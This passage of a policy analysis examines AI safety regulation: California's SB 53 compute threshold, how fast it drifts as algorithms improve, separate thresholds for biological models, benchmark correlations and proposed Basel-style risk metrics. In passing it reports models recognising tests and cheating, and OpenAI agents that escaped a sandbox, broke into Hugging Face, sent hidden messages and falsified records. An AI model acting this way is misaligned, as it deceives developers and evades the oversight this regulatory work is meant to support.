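The problem affects a rule with one pass mark as much as one that weighs twenty scores. The simplest rule, which names a single published test in a statute, may be the easiest for a model to recognise as a test. Varied and unannounced tests should work better, so some detail helps here. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) goes further and says that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo, which became known for testing models for deception, now prioritises studying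 how training produces it.

### Requirements that partial knowledge can support

Lawmakers need not wait for a complete theory. Medicine has often used treatments that worked before anyone knew why, and AI developers are getting better at reducing failures they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten, also worked on larger models, and did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

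Some of this progress may be less than it seems, since a model that is better at recognising tests would also have a lower measured cheating rate. Chen and colleagues partly address this by checking their methods with a separate audit that runs over many turns of conversation. Even so, the results are strong enough to support some specific requirements, especially those that would do little harm if the theory behind them turned out to be wrong:

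| Requirement | What has to be true for it to work | Cost if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise signs of cheating in reasoning | Models that stop mentioning shortcuts stop taking them | Cheating continues and becomes harder to detect |
| Have agents review one another's work | Reviewers catch failures of the whole system | False reassurance and extra computing costs |
| Put one agent in charge of a team's safety | That agent tests the whole system and fixes what it finds | Some false reassurance and extra computing costs |
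| Disclose whether graders saw a model's reasoning | Regulators or auditors can use the information | Some paperwork |

The disclosure requirement looks best on current evidence. With it, an auditor would have known to distrust the 61% fall in Google's run, and it would remain useful if later research showed that penalties on reasoning are sometimes safe. Experiments support putting one agent in charge of safety, but they cover only one family of models and a few tasks, so this rule may belong in guidance that a regulator can revise quickly rather than in a statute.

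All these experiments measure failures that happen often enough to count, such as missed sepsis cases over about 30 runs of each model and team design. Researchers will probably be much slower to learn what causes the most severe harms.

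## California's compute line and the powerful models below it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This coverage rule is about as simple as one can be, and applying it requires no theory of why models misbehave. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, so its first year is a test of how a simple rule performs under regime shifts.

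The early results for California's compute line are poor. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with much less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement.

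### What the threshold triggers

The Legislature did not explain why it chose 10²⁶. It said it aimed to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might later pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10²⁶ to decide which developers must report to the federal government, while the European Union's AI Act used 10²⁵.

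In 2025, the leading models seemed likely to cross the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold soon. That March, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The statement appears on the blog of Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI.

SB 53 sorts developers by revenue as well as sorting models by compute:

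| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Every frontier developer |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | Every frontier developer |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
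| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |

Most of these duties attach to individual models. A company that trains one model above the threshold has to report on that model, but not on an equally capable one that it trained more efficiently. The whistleblower rules, however, protect employees who report dangers from any of the company's general-purpose models.

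The law does not make developers publish how much compute they used, though a model's public report must list its release date, languages and intended uses, among other things. Outsiders had to wait for a voluntary statement to learn that most of a leading company's models were below California's threshold, whereas anyone can look up a large bank's leverage ratio.

### The debate before the law

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that training compute works as a first filter because it correlates with capability, is easy to calculate, and is available to developers and regulators before training begins. They did not think it should decide which safeguards a model needs, and supporters of thresholds never argued that compute measures danger precisely. Sara Hooker replied the same year that the relationship between compute and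 risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to rely on, as smaller models repeatedly outperformed larger ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom at first sided with the critics. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts his argument that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but imposes lighter duties.

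In between, experts whom Newsom had convened published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. They considered compute a useful but imperfect measure, best combined with others. They advised lawmakers to allow for changing both the threshold and the measure itself. California followed only part of this advice.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, said that the break-in by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quoted the remark, which could refer to the compute threshold or to the seriousness of the incident. The statute requires a report only if a frontier model was involved and the event was a "critical safety incident", of which it lists four kinds:

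| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, which leads to death or injury | No deaths or injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Far less harm |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no injuries |
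| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The incident arguably fits the fourth kind because the agents exchanged hidden messages and falsified some of their records. A lawyer could dispute whether they aimed this at OpenAI's controls, and whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also exempts deception during a test designed to elicit it, but this exemption applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The exemption is therefore narrower than KQED suggests when it describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

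State officials evidently did not think the break-in qualified. The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests that the break-in did not meet the law's definition of an incident. McCandlish instead said, according to IT之家, that relying on the compute threshold had left the break-in outside the rules.

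Both could be right. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's models were above 10²⁶ FLOP. The law also defines a frontier model as one that its developer "trained" with that much compute, so it arguably does not cover an unfinished model that has not yet used it. But the break-in would probably have fallen outside the law's definition of an incident anyway, so lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would not clearly have made it reportable. Lawmakers would also have to drop the requirement that somebody die, suffer injury or lose a billion dollars.

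Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it had several triggers. Its definition of an incident may have covered the break-in, but the bill had the same compute threshold, so it would have been just as unclear whether it applied to OpenAI's models at all.

In September 2026 Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The resulting recommendations, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would change much more than the threshold:

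- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and maintain verified plans for shutting models down.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

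If "all" companies means every company, compute would no longer determine who has to meet the basic standards. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### What Anthropic disclosed

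McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone would miss some powerful models, and he wanted regulators to also look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers.

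The statement is somewhat credible because it goes partly against Anthropic's interest. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a lower threshold would probably bring more of its models than theirs under regulation. He also acknowledged that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively.

This is still one company's statement about its own models, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, noted that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the thread, McCandlish also clarified that his totals include reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts it too, so the models are not below the threshold merely because he left out part of their training.

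If he is right about efficiency, the threshold can perversely exempt developers because their methods are better. Suppose two developers build equally dangerous models, one with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the other, using better methods, with 5 × 10²⁵. SB 53 covers only the first developer, although the second is more likely to have the most capable model next year.

The threshold also does not separate older models from newer ones. Sonnet 3.7 was below it in early 2025, and so were most of the much more capable models Anthropic released in 2026.

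### How fast the threshold drifts

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. The capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP then takes, after t years,

compute needed = 10²⁶ / gᵗ

With g = 3, this is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. A developer could then train a model as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind using about a ninth of the compute that triggers the law.

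Threefold is the traditional estimate. It comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023 by Ho and colleagues, and covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later training. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.)

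A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected on LessWrong that the higher figures depend mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could then match them with much less compute without any great advance. However, at some capability levels that exclude these models, the compute needed still fell by a factor of 16 to 26 a year. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it was.

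The agreement among lower estimates also offers little reassurance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of around threefold progress a year measure different things: two measure the efficiency of training, and one measures the efficiency of running a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale, gives estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

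For SB 53, MIRI's question is closer to the right one. The law counts compute from all stages of training, and a regulator worried about a dangerous capability needs to know how little compute anyone needs to reach it, whether or not the method is original. The true rate is therefore probably well above threefold, though 60-fold may be too high.

AI may also be raising the rate of progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't verify much of this.

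METR measured performance on tasks, not the compute needed to reach it, so its result doesn't convert directly into a value of g. But if efficiency also improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold, because two years of progress would fit into one. The table includes that case:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
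|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

According to the last column, Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset about two years of drift at the traditional rate, but less than a year at the rates MIRI found.

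### Compute outside the original training run

The threshold dates from a time when developers improved models mostly by training them on more text. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities has grown about 90% faster since April 2024. This speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason before answering and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

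SB 53 accounts for part of this shift by including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in its compute count. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses that OpenAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its o3 model as on pretraining GPT-4, and that developers had room to use around 30 times more. But compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count than compute for pretraining, because a model makes many attempts at each task, other models may grade them, and training may discard most of them. The statute does not specify how much of this compute counts toward the total.

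It also doesn't mention the compute used to produce a model's training data. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so the small model acquires some of the larger one's abilities with relatively little compute. If a developer spends 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the large model and 10²⁴ on the small one, the small model is far below the threshold on a natural reading of the law. A developer could use distillation to avoid the rules, but most use it because small models are cheaper to run.

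The threshold's biggest omission is the compute used to run a model. Generating one token takes roughly two FLOP per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If 1,200 copies each work through 10 million tokens, they use about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is only 0.04% of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to train such a model on 10 trillion tokens. Yet this work could let the copies do things that a model could not do in a single short answer.

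No training threshold can fix this, because a developer does not know before training how long users will let a model run. In *AI #172*, the AI blogger Zvi endorsed a proposal that developers' own safety policies should account for the compute used to run a model, and that evaluations should estimate what the model can do at several compute budgets. A rule based on this proposal would be more accurate but also more detailed.

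### When a shift moves the proxy

Regime shifts make old data useless, which is supposed to favour simple rules. In the earlier example, where a shift left 200 usable observations, the simple rule had an added error of 0.055, compared with 0.10 for the detailed rule.

That calculation assumed that the simple rule's squared bias stayed at 0.05 after the shift. If the shift also weakened the link between the proxy and the harm, raising the squared bias to 0.20, the simple rule's error would be 0.205. The detailed rule would then have the lower error, because the crossover would fall from 380 observations to 95.

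The simple rule would still do better with very little data. With 50 observations, its error would be 0.22, against 0.40 for the detailed rule. Regulators have far fewer than 50 observations of catastrophic harm from AI, so the drift in compute is not a good reason to replace the threshold with a formula fitted to past harms. But the drift does mean that regime shifts do not automatically favour simple rules. They count against a rule like SB 53's to the extent that they move its proxy, compute.

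The leverage ratio has less of this problem because its link to insolvency is arithmetic. Changes in the financial system can affect how likely a large loss is, but not how much loss a bank's capital can absorb. By contrast, the capabilities of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP depend on when it is trained and who trains it.

Testing a model's capabilities directly avoids this drift. But a developer can run such tests only after much of the training is over, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

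### Updating the threshold

Lawmakers can change the compute threshold if it misses powerful models. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to recommend changes. The law favours definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know early whether they are covered.

But the department can only advise. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency set compute thresholds by regulation. In July 2025, a version of SB 53 still let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By September, legislators had removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis (2025). They had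 also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

Changing the number therefore takes a new law. California bills usually take effect the following January, and faster action needs a two-thirds vote, a budget measure or some kind of executive action (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the Legislature passed an ordinary bill in 2027, the new threshold would apply from January 2028, two years after SB 53 took effect. By then, the compute needed to reach the original capability would have fallen ninefold at the slowest rate in the table and 256-fold at MIRI's lower estimate.

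Lawmakers could instead write a schedule into the statute that lowers the threshold automatically each year. This would add one parameter to the rule, the rate of decline, and nobody knows its value to within a factor of ten. Depending on the estimate used, a threshold meant to track 10²⁶ could end up anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²² after two years.

It isn't obvious whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Under SB 53, the department is meant to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and says leading models use roughly 10²⁷, about 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). On his figures, a rule that follows the frontier should have a higher threshold. But if lawmakers care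 about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to break into other companies' systems, the threshold should fall as developers need less compute to build models with that ability.

McCandlish's disclosure suggests that 10²⁷ is too high as a general description of leading models, at least at Anthropic. Sacks's objection to a fixed threshold is stronger, because more companies will reach 10²⁵ FLOP as computing gets cheaper. He predicts that the proposed bill will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Covering those models would be a false alarm if better defences had made their level of capability harmless by then, but not if they were still dangerous despite being behind the frontier.

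### Using compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler proposed addressing most of these problems by using compute only to select models for closer study. Tests would then determine which of those models need strict safeguards. SB 53 already works partly this way, since it requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds and assess their frontier models against them.

When a threshold is used as a filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because later tests will clear the harmless model but nobody tests the one that was missed. Suppose the threshold catches 40% of the dangerous models and the tests identify 90% of those. Together they catch 36%, and even perfect tests would catch only 40%. If a lower threshold caught 95% of the dangerous models, the same tests would identify about 86% of all dangerous models.

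So a filter should have a low threshold, and McCandlish's disclosure is strong evidence that 10²⁶ is too high. Lowering it would add little burden under the present law, because a startup above the threshold with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

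A law could rely more on revenue to decide which models it covers. It might cover every general-purpose model from a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, however much compute the model used. Coverage would then not depend on how efficient the developer's algorithms were, and the law would have covered all of Anthropic's 2026 models if the company's revenue was high enough. But it would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model, which becomes more likely as the compute needed falls. Covering developers that exceed either a revenue threshold or a low compute threshold would close part of that gap, much as a few capital ratios together caught bank failures that one ratio missed.

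The November recommendations would make false alarms more expensive, because independent testing at every stage of development costs far more than a web page of basic facts. A small company might not be able to afford it. If California adopts the recommendations, it will have stronger reasons both to lower the threshold and to keep ordinary models out. It could avoid this conflict by setting a low threshold for the reporting duties and reserving the expensive duties for models that tests have shown to be dangerous.

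## Whether one number can track biological, cyber and loss-of-control risk

Frontier AI poses several dangers with different causes, so a number that ranks models correctly by one danger may rank them wrongly by another. Suppose a model that could help design a dangerous virus takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while hundreds of harmless chatbots take 10²⁵. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the virus model would also cover every chatbot. Lowering the threshold every year to allow for better algorithms would not solve this problem, because the chatbots would still rank above the virus model.

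The flat charges on CCC-C loans and hedged derivatives failed for a similar reason. If the dangers of AI differ this much, scarce data is a weak argument for a single crude measure, because the measure's bias could be larger than the variance it avoids.

### What drives each danger

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. They can be dangerous at a much smaller scale than a chatbot. Evo 2, the largest such model when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described it, took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 2% of California's threshold. The center still thought that a very small number of biological models posed risks comparable to those of frontier systems.

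The capabilities of biological models depend heavily on their training data. Leaving viral proteins out of the data for ESM3, a protein model, noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related tests. Two biological models trained with the same compute can therefore differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a pathogen.

General agents can carry out cyberattacks, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did. Training that makes a model good at programming also helps it find flaws in software, so a measure of general ability should track cyber ability fairly well. The risk also depends on what tools an agent has and how long it can run.

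Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot easily stop it. The risk depends on what the model can do, what it tends to do, what permissions it has and who monitors it. A model's training compute is the same whether it runs in a sealed test environment or has write access to a company's software, even though the risk differs.

| Danger | Main drivers | What training compute misses |
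|---|---|---|
| Misuse of biological models | Training data, specialised design | Small models trained on dangerous data |
| Cyberattacks by general agents | Programming ability, tools, running time | Better algorithms and long runs |
| Loss of control | Ability, tendencies, permissions, oversight | Everything about the setting |

These dangers also interact. The Center for Health Security notes that language models can now work directly with biological models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that general agents may help users restore abilities that a biological tool's developers had deliberately removed. A biological tool that is fairly safe when a novice uses it may be less safe when a capable agent operates it.

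### The lower threshold for biology

The US government once responded to this problem by setting a separate compute threshold for biological models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that President Biden's 2023 executive order set it at 10²³ FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2 used about 22 times as much compute as the biological threshold, so it would be covered by that threshold but not by the general one.

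Compute is less clearly the right measure for biology, wherever the threshold is set. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says that compute strongly predicts the capabilities of chatbots, but that how well it predicts those of biological tools is an open question. According to Epoch AI, the best protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as more specialised biology models. A compute threshold would therefore tend to catch the protein language models first, whether or not they were more dangerous.

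Waiting for biological models to grow large enough to cross a higher threshold would not work well either. Villalobos and Atanasov compiled data on more than 360 of these models and found that they scaled up rapidly from 2017 to 2021, then slowed notably. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that safeguards triggered only by compute may come too late.

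The detailed alternative is to assess each tool. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index of 57 leading tools, with 13 rated red (high concern) and 15 amber (needing case-by-case follow-up). These ratings are far more informative than a FLOP count, but RAND acknowledges that such assessments are mostly static, and somebody has to repeat them as new tools appear.

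A rule could also apply to the data instead of the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends restricting access to a narrow set of data types and leaving most biological data open, partly because AI is becoming easier to obtain while biological data remain relatively costly to produce and require expertise. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) adds that open tools and data are more worrying than those of drug companies, which already restrict access, though restricting the open ones could slow science.

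Applying a data rule doesn't require estimating a model's abilities, but someone has to list the dangerous data. The 2023 order had a smaller version of this problem, because its drafters had to choose two thresholds instead of one and decide which models counted as biological. A model trained on 40% biological sequences and 60% text would presumably have faced the higher threshold, even if it had learned a lot about viruses.

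### How far test scores rise together

If models that are good at one thing are nearly always good at everything else, one number could stand for many abilities. Factor analysis is a standard way to check. Picture a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst gives every model one hidden score and every test one weight, and chooses them so that score times weight reproduces the table as closely as possible. The share of the variation that this reproduces shows how much the tests have in common. (Several studies of AI use a close relative called principal component analysis, in which the hidden score is the "first component".)

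*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. One component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within a family of models that one developer had built in the same way, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, the weakness that the drift in California's threshold exposed.

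Broader data give a lower figure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the scores behind a 39-benchmark index and found that the first component explained about half the variation. A second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, were better at working as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their general ability would predict.

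Part of the gap between 80% and a half may be arithmetic. If every pair of m tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains

share = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance across five tests but 51% across 39. A study with fewer tests therefore gets a higher percentage from the same correlation.

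Mixing old and new models also inflates the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across all benchmark pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It cautions that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. For example, GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would do worse than Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly everything. One number is therefore less useful to a regulator comparing this year's models than these correlations suggest.

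Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect by subtracting the trend over time from each test's scores. Across 19 models and five tests, one component explained 90% of the variation before the subtraction and 77% after it, so the common factor does not only reflect newer models being better.

Krakauer also thinks the factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024. The later group contained only four models, and with four models the first component must explain at least a third of the variation, even if the scores are random. The analysis needs repeating with more models before the drop could justify abandoning a general measure.

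The largest of these studies, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), used more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, though many were variants of a few base models. It compared six possible structures for the scores. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted answers that the researchers had held back. A more flexible version, which let the separate factors correlate, fitted the sample slightly better but predicted the held-back answers much worse, so extra detail did harm here too. The study also found that as models grow, progress on one benchmark can go with losses on another.

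For general-purpose models, the data are evidence against the simplest version of the objection, because abilities rise together. A good general index would probably rank these models by cyber ability reasonably well. But none of these studies tested biological sequence models, which do not answer exam questions or write programs, so the general factor provides no evidence about them.

Most benchmarks also use tasks with easily checked results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by frontier agents. If the gap is growing, a rising benchmark score increasingly overstates what a model can do on long, messy projects.

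A benchmark index probably tracks cyber risk better than loss-of-control risk. An agent can check whether it has broken into a computer, but it has no such test along the way when evading human oversight for months, and the index may be a poor measure of its ability to do so.

### Why similar abilities can carry different risks

Even a perfect measure of ability would not measure risk, which also depends on who can use a model and what safeguards it has. Suppose two models are equally able to help with a cyberattack and have the same benchmark scores. One company lets only vetted customers use its model and blocks dangerous requests. The other publishes its model's weights, so anyone can run it and remove the safeguards.

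*FORTRESS* (2025) measures models' safeguards rather than their capabilities. Experts wrote 500 prompts that try to get a model to help with threats to national security or public safety, and paired each with a harmless counterpart. Each of the 26 models tested gets one score for how risky its answers to the dangerous prompts are and another for how often it refuses the harmless ones.

A simple formula shows how much this can weaken a metric. Assume that risk equals ability multiplied by exposure, where exposure covers access, safeguards and setting. On a logarithmic scale the two add up. If exposure is unrelated to both ability and the metric, then

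correlation with risk = (correlation with ability) / √(1 + v)

where v is the variance of exposure divided by the variance of ability. Take a metric that has a correlation of 0.9 with ability. If every developer used the same safeguards and access rules against cyberattacks, v would be zero and the metric would also have a correlation of 0.9 with cyber risk. For loss of control, permissions and oversight might differ so much between deployments that v is 8. The correlation with that risk is then 0.9/√9, or 0.3.

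The square of a correlation is the share of variation that the metric explains, so this metric explains 81% of the variation in cyber risk and 9% of the variation in loss-of-control risk. The values of v are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation may also overstate how well the metric tracks risk. If developers put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, exposure falls as ability rises, and the metric's correlation with risk is even lower.

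### Sorting models for closer scrutiny

Supporters of crude metrics have a good reply, which is that a metric only has to pick out models for closer scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler proposed for compute. How many errors such a filter makes depends on the correlation between the metric and the risk. If both follow bell curves, the metric in the example performs like this:

| | Cyber risk | Loss-of-control risk |
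|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the metric | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Variation explained | 81% | 9% |
| Share of the riskiest tenth caught by flagging the top tenth | 69% | 22% |
| Share of models to flag to catch 90% of the riskiest tenth | 19% | 76% |

The metric is a good filter for cyber risk, because a regulator who uses it to choose a fifth of the models to study will see nearly all of the worst ones. It hardly filters for loss of control, where the regulator would have to study three-quarters of the models to catch 90% of the riskiest tenth.

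Another reply is to use several crude metrics, as with the three bank ratios, and flag any model that exceeds the threshold on at least one. Suppose biological, cyber and loss-of-control risk each had its own metric that correlated with it at 0.9. Flagging the top 19% of models on each metric would catch at least 90% of the riskiest tenth for each risk. If the metrics were unrelated to one another, this would flag about 47% of models, well below the 76% that had to be flagged using a single metric for loss of control alone.

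This is a strong answer to the objection in principle, and the 10²³ threshold for biology was a rough attempt at it. But the answer assumes the 0.9, and a regulator can't know how well a metric tracks a danger without cases in which the danger occurred.

### Three metrics modelled on Basel III

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a small set of metrics, modelled on bank capital rules, for AI systems that companies use internally. A riskier deployment would need larger "buffers" (more testing, more isolation from networks and slower expansion), much as a riskier loan book needs more capital.

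The proposal's measure of potential damage is Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) is the total number of hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with hours counting for less if the tester works for the developer or has limited access. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), also from 0 to 1, reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

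Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The rule uses the top of each range, so that a company which discloses little faces stricter treatment:

| Metric | The hypothetical agent | Illustrative threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | In the top risk tier |
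| CRTH | 588 weighted hours | 1,000 | Too little testing |
| ARS | 0.62 | 0.75 | Not robust enough |

The agent would lose its write access to other software until an independent audit, and the company could not give it more users or tools.

Including autonomy and reach in the formula accounts for the setting in which a model is used, which training compute does not measure. But ECAR mainly measures loss-of-control risk. Even with full marks for autonomy and reach, Evo 2 would score at most 2.25 × 10²⁴, less than a twentieth of the top tier's threshold. With a realistic autonomy score, it would score close to zero. Mehta does not rely on ECAR for biology. The proposal has a separate channel for reporting dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, and a dangerous test result alone can tighten the controls. This is a sensible design, and by adopting it Mehta concedes that the metrics cannot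 cover every danger.

### Whether anyone could calibrate them

Mehta describes the thresholds as illustrative and the weights for testers' access as placeholders. They would be harder to replace with real values for some metrics than for others.

ECAR would be the hardest. Training compute is a count, but autonomy and reach are judgements, and the ranges in the example allow any score from 1.65 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵. Multiplying the three factors together is itself an assumption. Compare Mehta's agent, at its central values, with an invented one that has a third of the compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.8:

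| | Mehta's agent | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Damage proportional to reach | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Damage proportional to the square root of reach | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

The order reverses. Only a record of actual damage could show which version is closer to the truth, and no such record exists.

The scales also shift as the industry changes. If the most autonomous system in the industry became twice as autonomous, an unchanged agent's autonomy score would halve, and so would its ECAR. Mehta considers this appropriate when monitoring the whole industry. But a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger would face the same problem as with a compute threshold that rises with the frontier.

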